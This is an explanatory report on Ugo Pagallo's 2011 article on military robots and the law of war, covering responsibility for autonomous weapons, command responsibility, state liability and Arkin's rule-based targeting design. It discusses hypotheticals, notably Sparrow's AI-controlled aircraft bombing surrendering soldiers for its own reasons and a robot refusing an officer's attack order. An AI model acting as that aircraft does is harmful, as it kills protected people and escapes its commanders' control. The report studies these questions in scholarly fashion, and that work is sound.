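# Ugo Pagallo's "Robots of Just War": Military Robots, the Laws of War and Human Responsibility

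## What Pagallo's article is about and the law it starts from

*Robots of Just War* (2011) is an article by Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar at the University of Turin, about what changes in the law of war when armies send robots into battle. It appeared in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, volume 24, issue 3. Lawyers divide the law of war into two parts. *Jus ad bellum* governs when a state may resort to war, and *jus in bello* governs how the parties may fight once war has begun, regardless of who started it. Pagallo discusses both and also asks who is responsible under criminal law when a robot does something that would be a crime if a human soldier did it.

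The philosopher John Sullins edited the issue, *Robotics* (2011), which surveys roboethics, the study of ethical questions raised by computers that can move and act among people. One article concerns robots that care for the old and the sick, but at least six concern war. The article directly before Pagallo's, Schulzke (2011), *Robots as weapons in just wars*, stays within *jus in bello*. Schulzke concludes that robots can show as much restraint as human soldiers, provided their programmers let them fire only at the most clearly hostile targets. Pagallo's subject is wider, because a robot's restraint in combat does not settle whether the war was lawful or who would be responsible if that restraint failed.

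### The three parts and the central claim

Pagallo starts with contracts and torts rather than warfare. A contract question arises when an army buys a robot that does not perform as the manufacturer promised. Tort law covers compensation for harm between parties who may have no contract, such as when a stray robot destroys a farmer's barn. The farmer can usually win in one of three ways: by showing that someone meant the harm, by showing that someone was careless, or by relying on a rule of strict responsibility, under which a party pays without any proof of intent or negligence. Strict responsibility suits robots fairly well because a court can decide who bears the risk without working out what anyone foresaw.

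Criminal law, which Pagallo discusses in the middle of the article, is harder to apply. A conviction normally requires a wrongful act (*actus reus*) and a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*). Pagallo identifies three notions that robots complicate: causality, predictability and human culpability. Suppose a robot that adapts its behaviour to what it meets in the field shoots a man who is surrendering. An officer deployed it, a company built it, and a programmer wrote the code that let it learn, so several people contributed indirectly to the shooting. Perhaps nobody could have predicted this particular shot, and nobody need have wanted it. The robot fired, but it has no intentions of the kind a criminal court looks for.

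In the last part, on robots in "just wars", Pagallo asks how robots affect each of two bodies of rules. He uses his own Latin labels for them, *bellum iustum* for the causes that make a war just and *ius belli* for conduct on the battlefield.

Pagallo's central claim is a prediction that the law will, for the first time, hold political leaders and "military commissioners" responsible for decisions that a robot soldier makes on its own. The phrase "military commissioners", which is odd in English, presumably means the people who order robots into service or into battle, though it is unclear whether this includes procurement officials.

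The law has long held superiors responsible for the acts of others. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be criminally liable for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known of and did not prevent or punish. Ordinarily, both the soldier who committed the crime and the superior who let it happen are guilty. With a robot, there is nobody in the soldier's place, and the superior answers alone for a decision that no human being took. "For the first time" is therefore a fair description of what the authorities would answer for, but it would be wrong if it meant that superiors had never before been liable for others' acts. The claim is also much more confident than some of the literature of the time. Sparrow had argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that none of the obvious candidates could satisfactorily bear the responsibility.

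### The article and the 2013 book

No free copy of the article's full text is available. The University of Turin's record has the abstract but no file. Pagallo's reasoning is easier to access in his 2013 book, *The Laws of Robots: Crimes, Contracts, and Torts*, whose third chapter builds on the article.

This report relies on the abstract for the article's division into three parts and its prediction about political and military authorities. It relies on the book for the detailed argument, which covers the history of just war theory, the two labels for proportionality explained below, and the call for a United Nations agreement on military robots. The book appeared two years after the article, so Pagallo may not have made every argument in the chapter by 2011.

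The article also joined a debate that was then quite small. It cites "How just could a robot war be?", a 2008 chapter by the philosopher Peter Asaro, according to PhilArchive's *Citations of* page for that chapter. Canning and Dabringer's *Ethical Challenges of Unmanned Systems* introduces a collection of interviews from about the same time that includes most of the leading contributors, among them Asaro, Sparrow, Sullins and Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who was designing software to keep armed robots within the laws of war.

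### When a state may go to war

The modern *jus ad bellum* is set out in the United Nations Charter of 1945, which forbids states to use force against one another, with two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force to restore peace. Article 51 also preserves a state's "inherent right" to defend itself, alone or with allies, if an armed attack occurs, until the Council has taken the measures needed. The state must report its actions to the Council immediately.

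Both exceptions applied after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Kuwait could fight back and ask other states for help without waiting for permission. In November the Security Council passed Resolution 678, which authorised the states helping Kuwait to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not withdrawn by 15 January 1991.

None of these rules refers to weapons, so using robots cannot make an unlawful invasion lawful or a lawful one unlawful. If robots matter to *jus ad bellum*, they do so indirectly, by influencing the people who decide whether to go to war. The usual worry is that a government that risks machines instead of its own soldiers will go to war too readily.

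### How the parties may fight

*Jus in bello*, which lawyers now mostly call international humanitarian law (IHL), is much longer. The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 restrict how wars are fought. For example, they ban poison and the killing of an enemy who has surrendered. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect people in the enemy's hands or out of the fight: the wounded, the shipwrecked, prisoners and civilians. Protocol I, on wars between states, and Protocol II, on civil wars, supplemented them in 1977.

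Most of the rules that a robot would have to follow when it attacks are in Protocol I, which is dated 8 June 1977 and came into force on 7 December 1978. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a study of how law can govern autonomous systems, traces the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions to articles 51 and 57 of the Protocol, and the duties of commanders to articles 86 and 87. Article 51 of the Protocol is unrelated to Article 51 of the UN Charter. The United States, which built most of the robots that Pagallo had in mind, signed Protocol I but never ratified it. It accepts many of the Protocol's rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

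Three ideas do most of the work in arguments about robot soldiers.

**Discrimination**, which lawyers also call distinction, is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An army may shell an ammunition depot on the edge of a town but not the town's market, even if it believes that panic there would end the war sooner. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. This exception is hard for both soldiers and machines to apply, because a man carrying a rifle may be a fighter or a shepherd guarding a flock.

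**Proportionality** has two senses, which Pagallo labels P1 and P2. P1 belongs to *jus ad bellum* and weighs the good that a war achieves against the evil it brings. A state that started a war that killed fifty thousand people to recover an uninhabited rock would violate P1, even if it had a good claim to the rock. P2 belongs to *jus in bello* and limits the force used within a war. Flattening a hospital full of patients to kill one enemy sniper firing from its roof would violate P2, even though the sniper is a lawful target.

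Pagallo's version of P2 is somewhat broader than the treaty rule. Protocol I forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Harm to enemy soldiers does not count. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to write the rule into software, because it determines what the program has to count. Both versions require weighing lives against military advantage, and the two have no common unit.

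**Double effect** is a doctrine from moral theology that scholars usually trace to Thomas Aquinas. It permits an act with both a good and a bad effect if the act is not wrong in itself, the person does not intend the bad effect or use it as the means to the good one, and the good effect is weighty enough to justify the bad one. For example, one pilot might bomb an arms factory, knowing that the blast will probably kill ten people in the houses next door, while another bombs the houses to frighten the factory's workers into staying at home. Both attacks kill ten people and stop production. The doctrine may permit the first attack, but it always forbids the second because the pilot's plan depends on those deaths.

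The treaties do not name double effect, but they take a similar approach. They ban attacks aimed at civilians outright and subject unintended harm to civilians to the test of proportionality. This approach is awkward to apply to robots. Discrimination and proportionality concern, at least in large part, what the attacker hits and could expect, but double effect depends on what the attacker intends, and for a robot one has to look for that intention in the people behind it.

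The two bodies of law apply independently. A soldier who follows IHL commits no war crime by fighting for an aggressor, while a soldier who shoots prisoners commits one even when defending an invaded country. A robot could therefore comply fully with *jus in bello* and still be used in an illegal war.

### Two thousand years, with an interruption

Pagallo describes the debate on just war as two thousand years old, which dates it roughly to Cicero. It took its classical form in the Middle Ages, when Aquinas set three conditions for a just war: a sovereign authority must wage it, it must have a just cause, and those who fight it must have a right intention.

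In *The Laws of Robots* Pagallo describes how the idea of just war declined and later returned. After the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, European states treated each other as sovereign equals with no judge above them. Since each sovereign could decide for itself whether its cause was just, the question lost most of its legal use, and going to war came to be seen as a sovereign's prerogative. Lawyers were left mainly with the conduct of war, and the Hague Conventions are a product of that outlook. The idea returned in two steps. After 1945 the UN Charter restricted resort to war, and the Nuremberg tribunal convicted German leaders of waging aggressive war. After 1991, with the Cold War over, the Security Council could act together more often, and politicians began to speak of just war again. President George H. W. Bush publicly used the term for the campaign against Iraq.

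This works as an outline, with some qualifications. States began to turn against war as a prerogative before 1945, since the signatories of the Kellogg–Briand Pact renounced it as an instrument of national policy in 1928. The Charter also departs from Aquinas in making the right to use force depend on an armed attack or authorisation from the Security Council. Without one of these, a state has no right to use force, however good its cause is morally.

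International criminal trials also resumed in the 1990s. The Security Council set up tribunals for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 and for Rwanda in 1994. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the permanent International Criminal Court, was adopted on 17 July 1998 and came into force on 1 July 2002. Pagallo's central claim, a prediction that the law will hold political and military leaders responsible, would have sounded fairly unconvincing when hardly any court could try them.

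### The machines of 2011

Pagallo takes his figures on the growth of military robotics from Peter W. Singer, then at the Brookings Institution in Washington. Singer's *Military Robots and the Laws of War* (2009) disputes the view, by then almost a cliché, that Iraq and Afghanistan had shown how little technology would matter in future wars. The American force that invaded Iraq in 2003 had no robots on the ground and a handful of drones in the air. By the end of 2008 there were about 12,000 ground robots, and the drone inventory had grown to more than 5,300.

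Congress had planned for more in the defence authorisation act for 2001, which set the goal that a third of deep-strike aircraft be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Sparrow describes the US Army's Future Combat Systems project as aiming for a "robot army" ready for deployment by 2012. The Pentagon cancelled the project in 2009.

These figures are weak evidence of autonomy, though. Many of the ground robots in Iraq dealt with roadside bombs while soldiers steered them from a safe distance. Crews in Nevada flew armed Predator drones over Afghanistan, and a person decided when to fire. The goal that Congress set was also for "unmanned, remotely controlled technology". Six years after Pagallo's article, Balistreri (2017) wrote in *Robot killer* that almost all robotic weapons in use still needed a human operator for the key decisions, and that lethal autonomous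 weapons did not yet exist.

Whether that last statement was true depends on the definition. On a common one, an autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Navy's Phalanx gun has done that since around 1980. Once a sailor switches it to automatic, it finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles by itself. Balistreri has in mind machines that choose whom to kill. Pagallo uses "robot soldier" more loosely than either of these, so readers have to check which kind of machine each argument concerns. When a person at a screen picks the target, that person can already be a suspect under ordinary criminal law, and the prediction that leaders will answer for an artificial soldier's decisions adds nothing to the case.

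The law on military robots was also unsettled. Bianchi and Hayim, in *Unmanned Warfare Devices and the Laws of War*, note that no treaty specifically prohibited or regulated unmanned means of warfare. The general rules of IHL applied to robots as to any other weapon, and Article 36 of Protocol I requires its parties to review the legality of each new weapon. But the Pentagon did not issue its first directive on autonomy in weapons until November 2012, and states did not begin to discuss the subject under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons until 2014.

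## Who answers when a robot soldier kills unlawfully

The debate about responsibility for robot soldiers usually starts from a case that Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, described in 2007. An aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made it clear that they want to surrender. It does so for bad reasons, not because it misidentified them or received confused orders. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the bombing would frighten other enemy troops. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

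### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow starts from the premise that a just war requires someone whom others can justly hold responsible for the deaths it causes. An army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. The rules on conduct also need a person to apply to, since a duty to spare civilians means little unless it is somebody's duty. Sparrow accepts that war will always produce some accidental deaths for which nobody is to blame, but objects to a weapon that typically produces them.

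Programmers should answer for an unlawful killing if they were careless. But if the manufacturer warned the army that a robot aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever sends it out takes on the risk. A system that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control, and blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

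Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, and Sparrow thinks this is right for existing weapons. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target and answers for those that do. But when an aircraft picks its own targets, the officer's orders only influence what it does. The more the aircraft really chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer.

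The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. A court could order its destruction, but Sparrow argues that this is punishment only if the machine can suffer in a way that people take seriously. A machine that could suffer like that would have the moral standing of a person, so sending it into battle in place of a soldier would still put someone at risk.

Keeping a human in charge of each decision to fire would avoid the problem for a while. Sparrow expects armies to give this up because battles are getting faster and an enemy can jam the link to the operator. He concludes that deploying such weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame. This is slightly weaker than saying that nobody can be held responsible, since an army can always blame an officer, even if unjustly.

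### Pagallo's reply

In *The Laws of Robots* Pagallo agrees that the robot itself cannot be held responsible, because robots lack *mens rea*. He holds commanders and political authorities strictly responsible for what their robots do, whatever the robots "decide", and manufacturers responsible for malfunctions. If an army deploys robots without testing their reliability, he wants the resulting harm to count as a war crime or a crime against humanity.

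When a human soldier disobeys orders and shoots a prisoner, the soldier's own guilty choice is a reason to blame the commander less. If a robot has no guilty mind, it is hard to see how its "decision" could reduce anyone's blame. Sparrow answers that some agents, such as child soldiers, have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' control but not enough to be responsible themselves.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) think that this example helps the other side. For some 25 years the Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in and around northern Uganda and made them fight. Simpson and Müller have no doubt that the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and the adult lieutenants who took part are responsible for the killings those children carried out. A person who gives a learner driver the keys and stays at home is negligent in the same way. This seems right, but it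 covers only people who hand over a dangerous task carelessly or with bad intentions, so it helps little in judging an officer who deploys a robot after careful testing.

In that officer's case, Pagallo simply accepts the unfairness that Sparrow objects to. This can be defended on the grounds that officers take command voluntarily, would know the rule in advance, and can keep the aircraft on the ground if they do not trust it. These are good reasons for making someone pay compensation or resign, but much weaker reasons for sending someone to prison, and Pagallo makes the claim in a chapter about crimes.

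### Four versions of the bombing

How well Pagallo's reply works depends on what the people behind the aircraft knew and did.

If the commander wanted the soldiers dead and set the aircraft to attack everything on that road, this is an ordinary war crime. The Rome Statute lists killing a combatant who has surrendered as a war crime, and its Article 30 normally requires intent and knowledge. This commander had both, so strict responsibility adds nothing here. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, a study of accountability for autonomous weapons, considers such cases easy. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, warns that proof may still be difficult, because operators and programmers all gave the machine something like orders and can blame each other. Crootof replies that courts regularly sort out such disputes.

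When the defect is known, criminal responsibility depends more on which court hears the case. If the manufacturer had found that at dusk the software sometimes mistakes raised arms for aimed rifles, and had told the army, but the commander flew the aircraft at dusk anyway, even Sparrow would hold the commander responsible. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for many war crimes, which roughly means seeing that a result is possible and going ahead regardless. Article 30 of the Rome Statute is narrower, because a person intends a consequence only if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2009 a pre-trial chamber of the International Criminal Court, in the case against the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, read this as excluding recklessness. A commander who knew that the software failed on one flight in fifty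 might therefore be guilty before the Yugoslavia tribunal but not before the International Criminal Court.

Pagallo would hold the manufacturer responsible if it hid the defect, but American law makes this difficult. According to Human Rights Watch, contractors that build to the government's precise specifications are immune from civil suits unless they deliberately concealed a known danger. That exception would apply here, but a separate immunity for wartime combat would probably still defeat the claim. Without immunity, relatives would have to prove that the software was defective. Human Rights Watch points out that a civilian's death does not prove a defect, since the law allows some civilian deaths in attacks on military targets. The relatives of the men in the column would have a stronger case, because no lawful design would have the aircraft bomb soldiers it had recognised as surrendering.

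Pagallo proposes a new crime for the third version, in which an army in a hurry skips the reliability tests and sends the aircraft out. Officials who suspected that it could not recognise a surrender and accepted the risk were reckless, while those who never considered the possibility were probably only negligent. The Red Cross commentary on the 1977 Protocols, which Crootof quotes, draws almost the same line. It treats a failure to seek precise information as culpable negligence, which calls for at least disciplinary measures. Under present law, an official might therefore do better by not asking for test results, which is a good argument for Pagallo's proposal.

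Crootof opposes making negligence a war crime, although there are precedents. In 1921 a German court convicted a captain of causing death through culpable negligence, and the Netherlands and Azerbaijan allow prosecutions for negligent war crimes. But lethal accidents are so common in war that, in Crootof's view, such a rule would make every commander a war criminal, and prosecutions would look political. The rule also could not stay limited to robots, because it is hard to explain why a careless robot attack is a crime when an equally careless artillery strike is not. The objection has less force against an offence of deploying an untested weapon, because officials decide whether to test months before a battle, with time to think, and a court can establish fairly easily whether they tested it.

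In the last version, the army tests the aircraft for two years against thousands of simulated surrenders, and the aircraft passes. Then it bombs the column because of a combination of smoke, low sun and a torn white sheet that nobody thought to test. Crootof calls this the hard kind of case and expects such accidents sooner or later with any complex weapon. Nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, so nobody has committed a war crime. Under Pagallo's rule, the commander and the political authorities are still responsible.

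### Could skipping the tests be a crime against humanity?

Under the present definition, an unlawful killing by a robot soldier would almost never count as a crime against humanity. Article 7 of the Rome Statute, as Saxon (2016) summarises it in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, requires that the criminal acts form part of a widespread or systematic attack directed against a civilian population, and that the accused know of that attack. The attack must also follow a state or organisation's policy.

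An army that skips tests to save time has not directed an attack against civilians, even if many civilians die. The column in Sparrow's case consisted of soldiers, so the bombing would not qualify unless it was part of a larger attack on civilians. The policy requirement is another obstacle. Under the court's *Elements of Crimes*, which spells out each offence, a state can in exceptional cases carry out such a policy by deliberately failing to act, but only if it consciously aims to encourage the attack. A court may not infer the policy from inaction alone.

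Using untested robots might amount to a crime against humanity if, for example, a government sent them into a rebellious province, learned that they were killing villagers by the hundred, and sent more because the killings kept the province quiet. But the crime would then be the campaign against the villagers, and thorough testing beforehand would not excuse it. Pagallo's claim about crimes against humanity therefore makes sense only as a proposal to change the law. His claim about war crimes is closer to existing law, at least when officials knew the risks.

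### Command responsibility is not strict

Command responsibility looks like a better basis for Pagallo's rule, because a court can convict a superior who never intended the crime. Courts have come closest to strict responsibility in the case of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. The United States hanged him in 1946 for atrocities by troops in the Philippines, although no direct evidence linked him to the crimes. Crootof notes that international tribunals have since rejected that approach.

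Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies the "should have known" test to military commanders who have effective command and control over their forces. Civilian superiors, who include most political leaders, are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. The Statute is therefore more lenient towards political authorities than towards officers, whereas Pagallo's rule covers both alike.

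Human Rights Watch finds four obstacles to using the doctrine for autonomous weapons:

- There is no crime by a subordinate, because the robot has no *mens rea*.
- The commander will often have had no warning of the attack.
- Nobody can punish a robot, and it may act too fast for anyone to stop it.
- For the same reasons, the commander may not have effective control.

A prosecution fails without an underlying crime, however careless the commander was. Lawmakers could remove this obstacle by rewriting the doctrine to cover unlawful acts by machines, but they would then have to settle what a commander should have known.

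Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, examine that question for autonomous cyber weapons. In the case of the Bosnian Croat general Tihomir Blaškić, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals chamber held that negligence was not enough and that the superior must have had information actually available to him that gave notice of offences. It rejected an argument similar to the claim that a commander who knows what a system can do should have known what it would do. Article 28 of the Rome Statute is deliberately broader, so that argument remains open at the International Criminal Court. But Malik and colleagues point out that a system working at machine speed may give a commander no warning before the harm is done.

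Commanders would have notice after the first bombing. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful act puts them on notice about that robot only or about every robot of the same model. If all the aircraft run the same software, notice should cover all of them, so the gap should shrink quickly once investigators document the first incident. It would shrink more slowly if each aircraft kept learning in the field and they began to behave differently. There may be nobody to convict for the first incident, whereas a human soldier who commits a crime can stand trial even if the commander suspected nothing.

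### Causation and foreseeability

Later in the chapter, Pagallo qualifies the strict rule. He grants that robots' growing autonomy makes causation and foreseeability harder to apply, and that strict liability and immunity do not cover every case. He also counts the immunity of military and political authorities for using robots in battle among the hard cases. This is hard to reconcile with the 2011 article, where Pagallo predicts without qualification that legal systems will hold those authorities responsible.

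Strict responsibility removes the need to prove fault, but a court must still find that the defendant caused the death. Suppose one air force built the aircraft, an ally retrained it on its own data, a third country's drone supplied the column's location, and the enemy was jamming the aircraft's sensors. If any one of these had been absent, the bombing might not have happened. Courts often choose among such causes by asking which results a defendant could have foreseen, so they still have to consider foreseeability, which strict responsibility was supposed to avoid.

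Pagallo could reply that the officer who launched the aircraft is always close enough to the death to answer for it. That is plausible for a single flight over a known road, but less so for an aircraft that patrols for weeks under a succession of commanders. Malik and colleagues describe a similar difficulty, where so much time may pass between the authorisation and the attack that a commander can deny knowing what the system did.

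### Making the state answer

Crootof agrees with Sparrow that convicting someone in the hard case would be unjust, but not that armies must therefore do without the weapons. Crootof proposes holding states responsible for "war torts", meaning serious violations of IHL. An intentional killing could be both a war crime and a war tort, while the unforeseeable bombing could only be a war tort. Tort law suits activities that society wants to continue as long as someone pays for the harm, whereas criminal law is for conduct that society wants to stop altogether. Crootof thinks autonomous weapons are too useful for an effective ban to be likely.

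This keeps much of what Pagallo wanted from strict responsibility but makes the state the defendant. A state can afford to pay, and it chooses which weapons to buy and how thoroughly to test them. The bombing is also easy to attribute to the state. Malik and colleagues rely on Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, under which the conduct of a state's organs is the conduct of the state. An air force is a state organ, so it does not matter whether a pilot or a program released the bomb. The stricter test of "effective control", which lawyers often raise in this debate, concerns groups outside the state.

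Some robot accidents might not count as violations. Many lawyers hold that a pilot who makes an honest and reasonable mistake about a target has not broken IHL, and states would probably say the same about a well-tested robot aircraft. The lawyer Michael Reisman, whom Crootof quotes, avoids the problem by arguing that states should compensate civilian victims whether or not the attack was lawful.

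Human Rights Watch accepts that assigning responsibility to the state would be relatively easy but does not think it is enough, because compensation without fault assigns no blame, deters little and does not recognise the victims as people who have been wronged. The organisation also doubts that victims could win in court, because the United States is immune from suits over policy choices, wartime combat and harm in foreign countries. After the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing 290 people, American courts dismissed the families' claims against both the government and the manufacturers of the ship's weapon system. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million in a settlement with Iran, without admitting legal liability. The case supports Crootof's point that states can pay when nobody is convicted, but the payment took eight years and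 a lawsuit by a government.

Saxon also wants state responsibility to supplement criminal trials, which come only after people have died, but emphasises design more. If humans and machines work as a team throughout an operation, a person will more often have known what was happening and been able to stop it. Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an offensive autonomous cyber weapon. The notice would not make anyone criminally liable, but ministers could no longer keep the decision inside the military. Of the six democratic oversight bodies they examined, at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today.

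### Must someone always be to blame?

Simpson and Müller question whether someone must answer for every unlawful death, as Sparrow and Pagallo largely assume. They compare robots to bridges. If a bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. If it collapses because someone drove a seven-ton truck over it despite a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame. But if it collapses in rain so heavy that it comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because building for such rain would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller use the term "tolerance level" for the reliability that a system ought to have.

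For armed robots, regulators would have to set the standard, engineers would have to build to it, and commanders would have to use the robots only in the conditions it was set for. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. A robot that met the standard might still kill, say, one non-combatant for every hundred combatants. Nobody would be to blame for that death, although someone might owe compensation.

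Simpson and Müller set two conditions to keep this from becoming a licence to shift risk from soldiers to foreign civilians. An army may use robots only if non-combatants on the opposing side then face a lower risk of unjust death than they would from an all-human army. It must also make that risk as low as is technically feasible.

In a model population of 20 million, each person faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy cuts the expected total to 11 but raises the risk for a million people fivefold, to 1 in 100,000, so expected deaths among them rise from 2 to 10.

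That policy is objectionable because it makes some people less safe for the benefit of others. Another policy removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest, which leaves 10 expected deaths. The risk is unequal, but everyone is safer than before. Simpson and Müller argue that robots meeting their conditions would be like this second policy, because the soldiers the robots replace would face no risk and the enemy's civilians would face less than they do now.

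On this view, an army could fly the well-tested aircraft even though nobody would be to blame if it bombed the column. But the comparison assumes the war would happen either way. If having robots makes a government more willing to go to war, civilians could be safer in each battle and still be in more danger overall. The argument also requires r2 to be lower than r1, which depends on how reliably a machine can recognise a civilian or a surrendering soldier.

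## Whether a robot can be programmed to obey the laws of war

Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known attempt to design armed robots that would endanger civilians less than human soldiers do, even if the robots sometimes made mistakes. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy's research office, adopt the same goal and think it sets a fairly low bar, given how many unlawful acts soldiers commit. A robot could also record everything its sensors detected, whereas soldiers cover for each other. According to *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, as many as 60% of Marines and 45% of soldiers would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

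### Arkin's five steps

In *The Laws of Robots* Pagallo describes Arkin's plan, in which programmers would write the laws of war and the rules of engagement into the robot's software as constraints. The rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how it may use force. Some constraints forbid an attack, for example on a hospital. Others, which come from the rules of engagement, require one, for example on any enemy convoy in a given area. One part of the software proposes an attack and another checks it. The robot holds fire unless a constraint requires the attack and none forbids it.

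Five conditions must hold before the robot may engage a target. In an invented example, a robot aircraft finds a mortar in a walled yard, with three men around it and a school across the road.

1. Human responsibility: a person must have authorised the robot to use lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. The squadron commander did this before take-off.
2. Military necessity: the attack must serve a military purpose. The mortar has shelled a nearby base twice that morning, and the rules of engagement list mortars as targets.
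3. Discrimination: the robot must be sufficiently confident that the target is military. Its software identifies the mortar with 98% confidence, and the commander has set a threshold of 95%. Two of the men are loading shells. The third is carrying a sack, and the software classifies him as a civilian.
4. Double intention: the robot must not aim at civilians, and it must also try to reduce the danger to them, even if this puts the robot at risk. It flies lower to get a better view, although someone may shoot it down, and waits until the pupils have gone home.
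5. Proportionality: the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive for a target of this value. A large bomb would almost certainly destroy the mortar but would also bring down the school. A small missile has a 70% chance of success and would probably kill the man with the sack. The robot fires the missile, provided that its programmers have rated a mortar as worth one civilian life.

Double intention comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who thought the doctrine of double effect required too little of soldiers. A pilot attacking a factory must accept some extra danger or loss to protect the people next to it, as well as not wanting to kill them. Lin and colleagues explain that Arkin expects robots to do better than soldiers here, because soldiers are understandably reluctant to risk their lives for strangers and a robot has no life to lose. But Walzer did not specify how much risk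 is enough. For robots this becomes largely a question of money, such as how many aircraft an army should be prepared to lose to save one civilian.

Arkin's group tested a prototype in simulation. In one scenario the software blocked an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because they were in a cemetery and its constraints protected cultural sites. In another it found a way to bomb a convoy without damaging a nearby hospital or block of flats, though the strike would probably kill the people in a taxi. The tests showed that a program can apply such rules once it has the facts, but the simulation supplied those facts, and the values for how much harm each target justified were hypothetical. Arkin acknowledged these limits, and in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* called the research "baby steps" towards a system that an army could use.

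### Pagallo's objection

Pagallo objects that discrimination and proportionality depend on context in ways the technology of the time could not handle. For example, if the man's sack contains fuses for the shells, he is taking a direct part in the fighting and is a lawful target. If it contains flour, and the mortar crew took over his yard that morning, he is a civilian in his own home. The two cases may look identical from the air. The mortar's military value also depends on facts the camera cannot show, such as whether the base has already been evacuated or a ceasefire is due in an hour.

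Pagallo draws support from Lin and colleagues, who doubt that the rules are precise enough to program. An order to minimise harm to civilians leaves open whether a robot should call off an attack only when it expects more civilian than enemy deaths, or even when it expects half as many. It also leaves open whether killing one senior commander justifies killing five civilians, or causing $10 million of unnecessary damage. A human officer can decide each case individually and defend the decision afterwards, but programmers have to choose a number beforehand, and every robot running their software will apply it. One could see this as an advantage, since it forces an army to state what it thinks a civilian's life is worth, but armies may not want to do so.

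Lin and colleagues are much more optimistic than this use of their work suggests. They think it would be acceptable to deploy autonomous robots as soon as extensive tests show that their mistakes are on average no worse than a typical soldier's. After that, there would be "little moral justification to keep them sidelined". They also imagine a robot that detects children through the walls of a house and refuses an order to attack from an officer who may not know they are there. Lin and colleagues leave open whose judgment should prevail, but the robot would have grasped the context better than the human.

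Their position is weakest on testing. They propose trials in places without people, followed by gradually harder ones, but admit that a battlefield will still produce situations nobody thought to test. In October 2007, a semi-autonomous cannon malfunctioned in South Africa and killed nine of the army's own soldiers. Lin and colleagues call this the first-generation problem, meaning that an army may learn how dangerous a robot is only from the first deaths it causes. The average is also an incomplete measure, because robots with the same software may all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas soldiers' mistakes vary.

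### What has changed since

Some of the technical objections from those years are now out of date. In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009), Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield argued that robots could neither tell combatants from non-combatants nor ensure a proportionate response. Sharkey later wrote in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* that sensors might recognise a human being but could reveal little else, and that British teenagers defeated surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. Since then, engineers have developed cars that keep to their lane, read traffic lights and respond to pedestrians. According to *Warfare*, autonomous weapons use very similar computer vision, so companies that improve it for consumers also help armies build more capable weapons.

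Better vision does not fully answer Pagallo. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow separates the challenges of machine perception from the role of context and reasoning in applying the rules of war. A camera that could read the label on the sack would help with perception. Working out why the man is in the yard requires reasoning about people, and the progress of driverless cars is only weak evidence that machines can do this. Israel's Iron Dome, another example in *Warfare*, can assess an incoming object by features such as its speed and direction, but it could not use these to work out the man's loyalties.

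*Warfare* describes a continuing dispute over whether machines can now, or ever will, satisfy the requirements of necessity, distinction and proportionality. Its newest references date from 2024, so it is a better guide to the legal argument than to what machines can do in 2026. Pagallo's objection was about the technology of its day, so it would no longer hold if a robot could interpret such scenes as well as a careful soldier. People would still need to decide how many civilian deaths a target justifies, because that choice is theirs to make however much the robot can see.

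### Giving robots an easier job

Another approach is to use robots only where the judgments are easier. John Canning of the US Naval Surface Warfare Center proposed that robots should target weapons rather than the people holding them. As Lin and colleagues describe it, enemy soldiers who refuse to drop their rifles in front of a robot accept a higher risk of harm when it disables the rifles. They also report Sharkey's reply that a robot might not reliably tell a weapon from another object, such as an ice cream cone that a child points at it.

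Canning's rule would not be safe for civilians even if the robot recognized weapons perfectly, because it would fire at a shepherd's rifle as readily as at an insurgent's. Harm to the person holding the weapon is also hard to call unintended when the robot shoots at something in that person's hands. The rule works much better for tanks and missile launchers, which are large and unlikely to belong to civilians.

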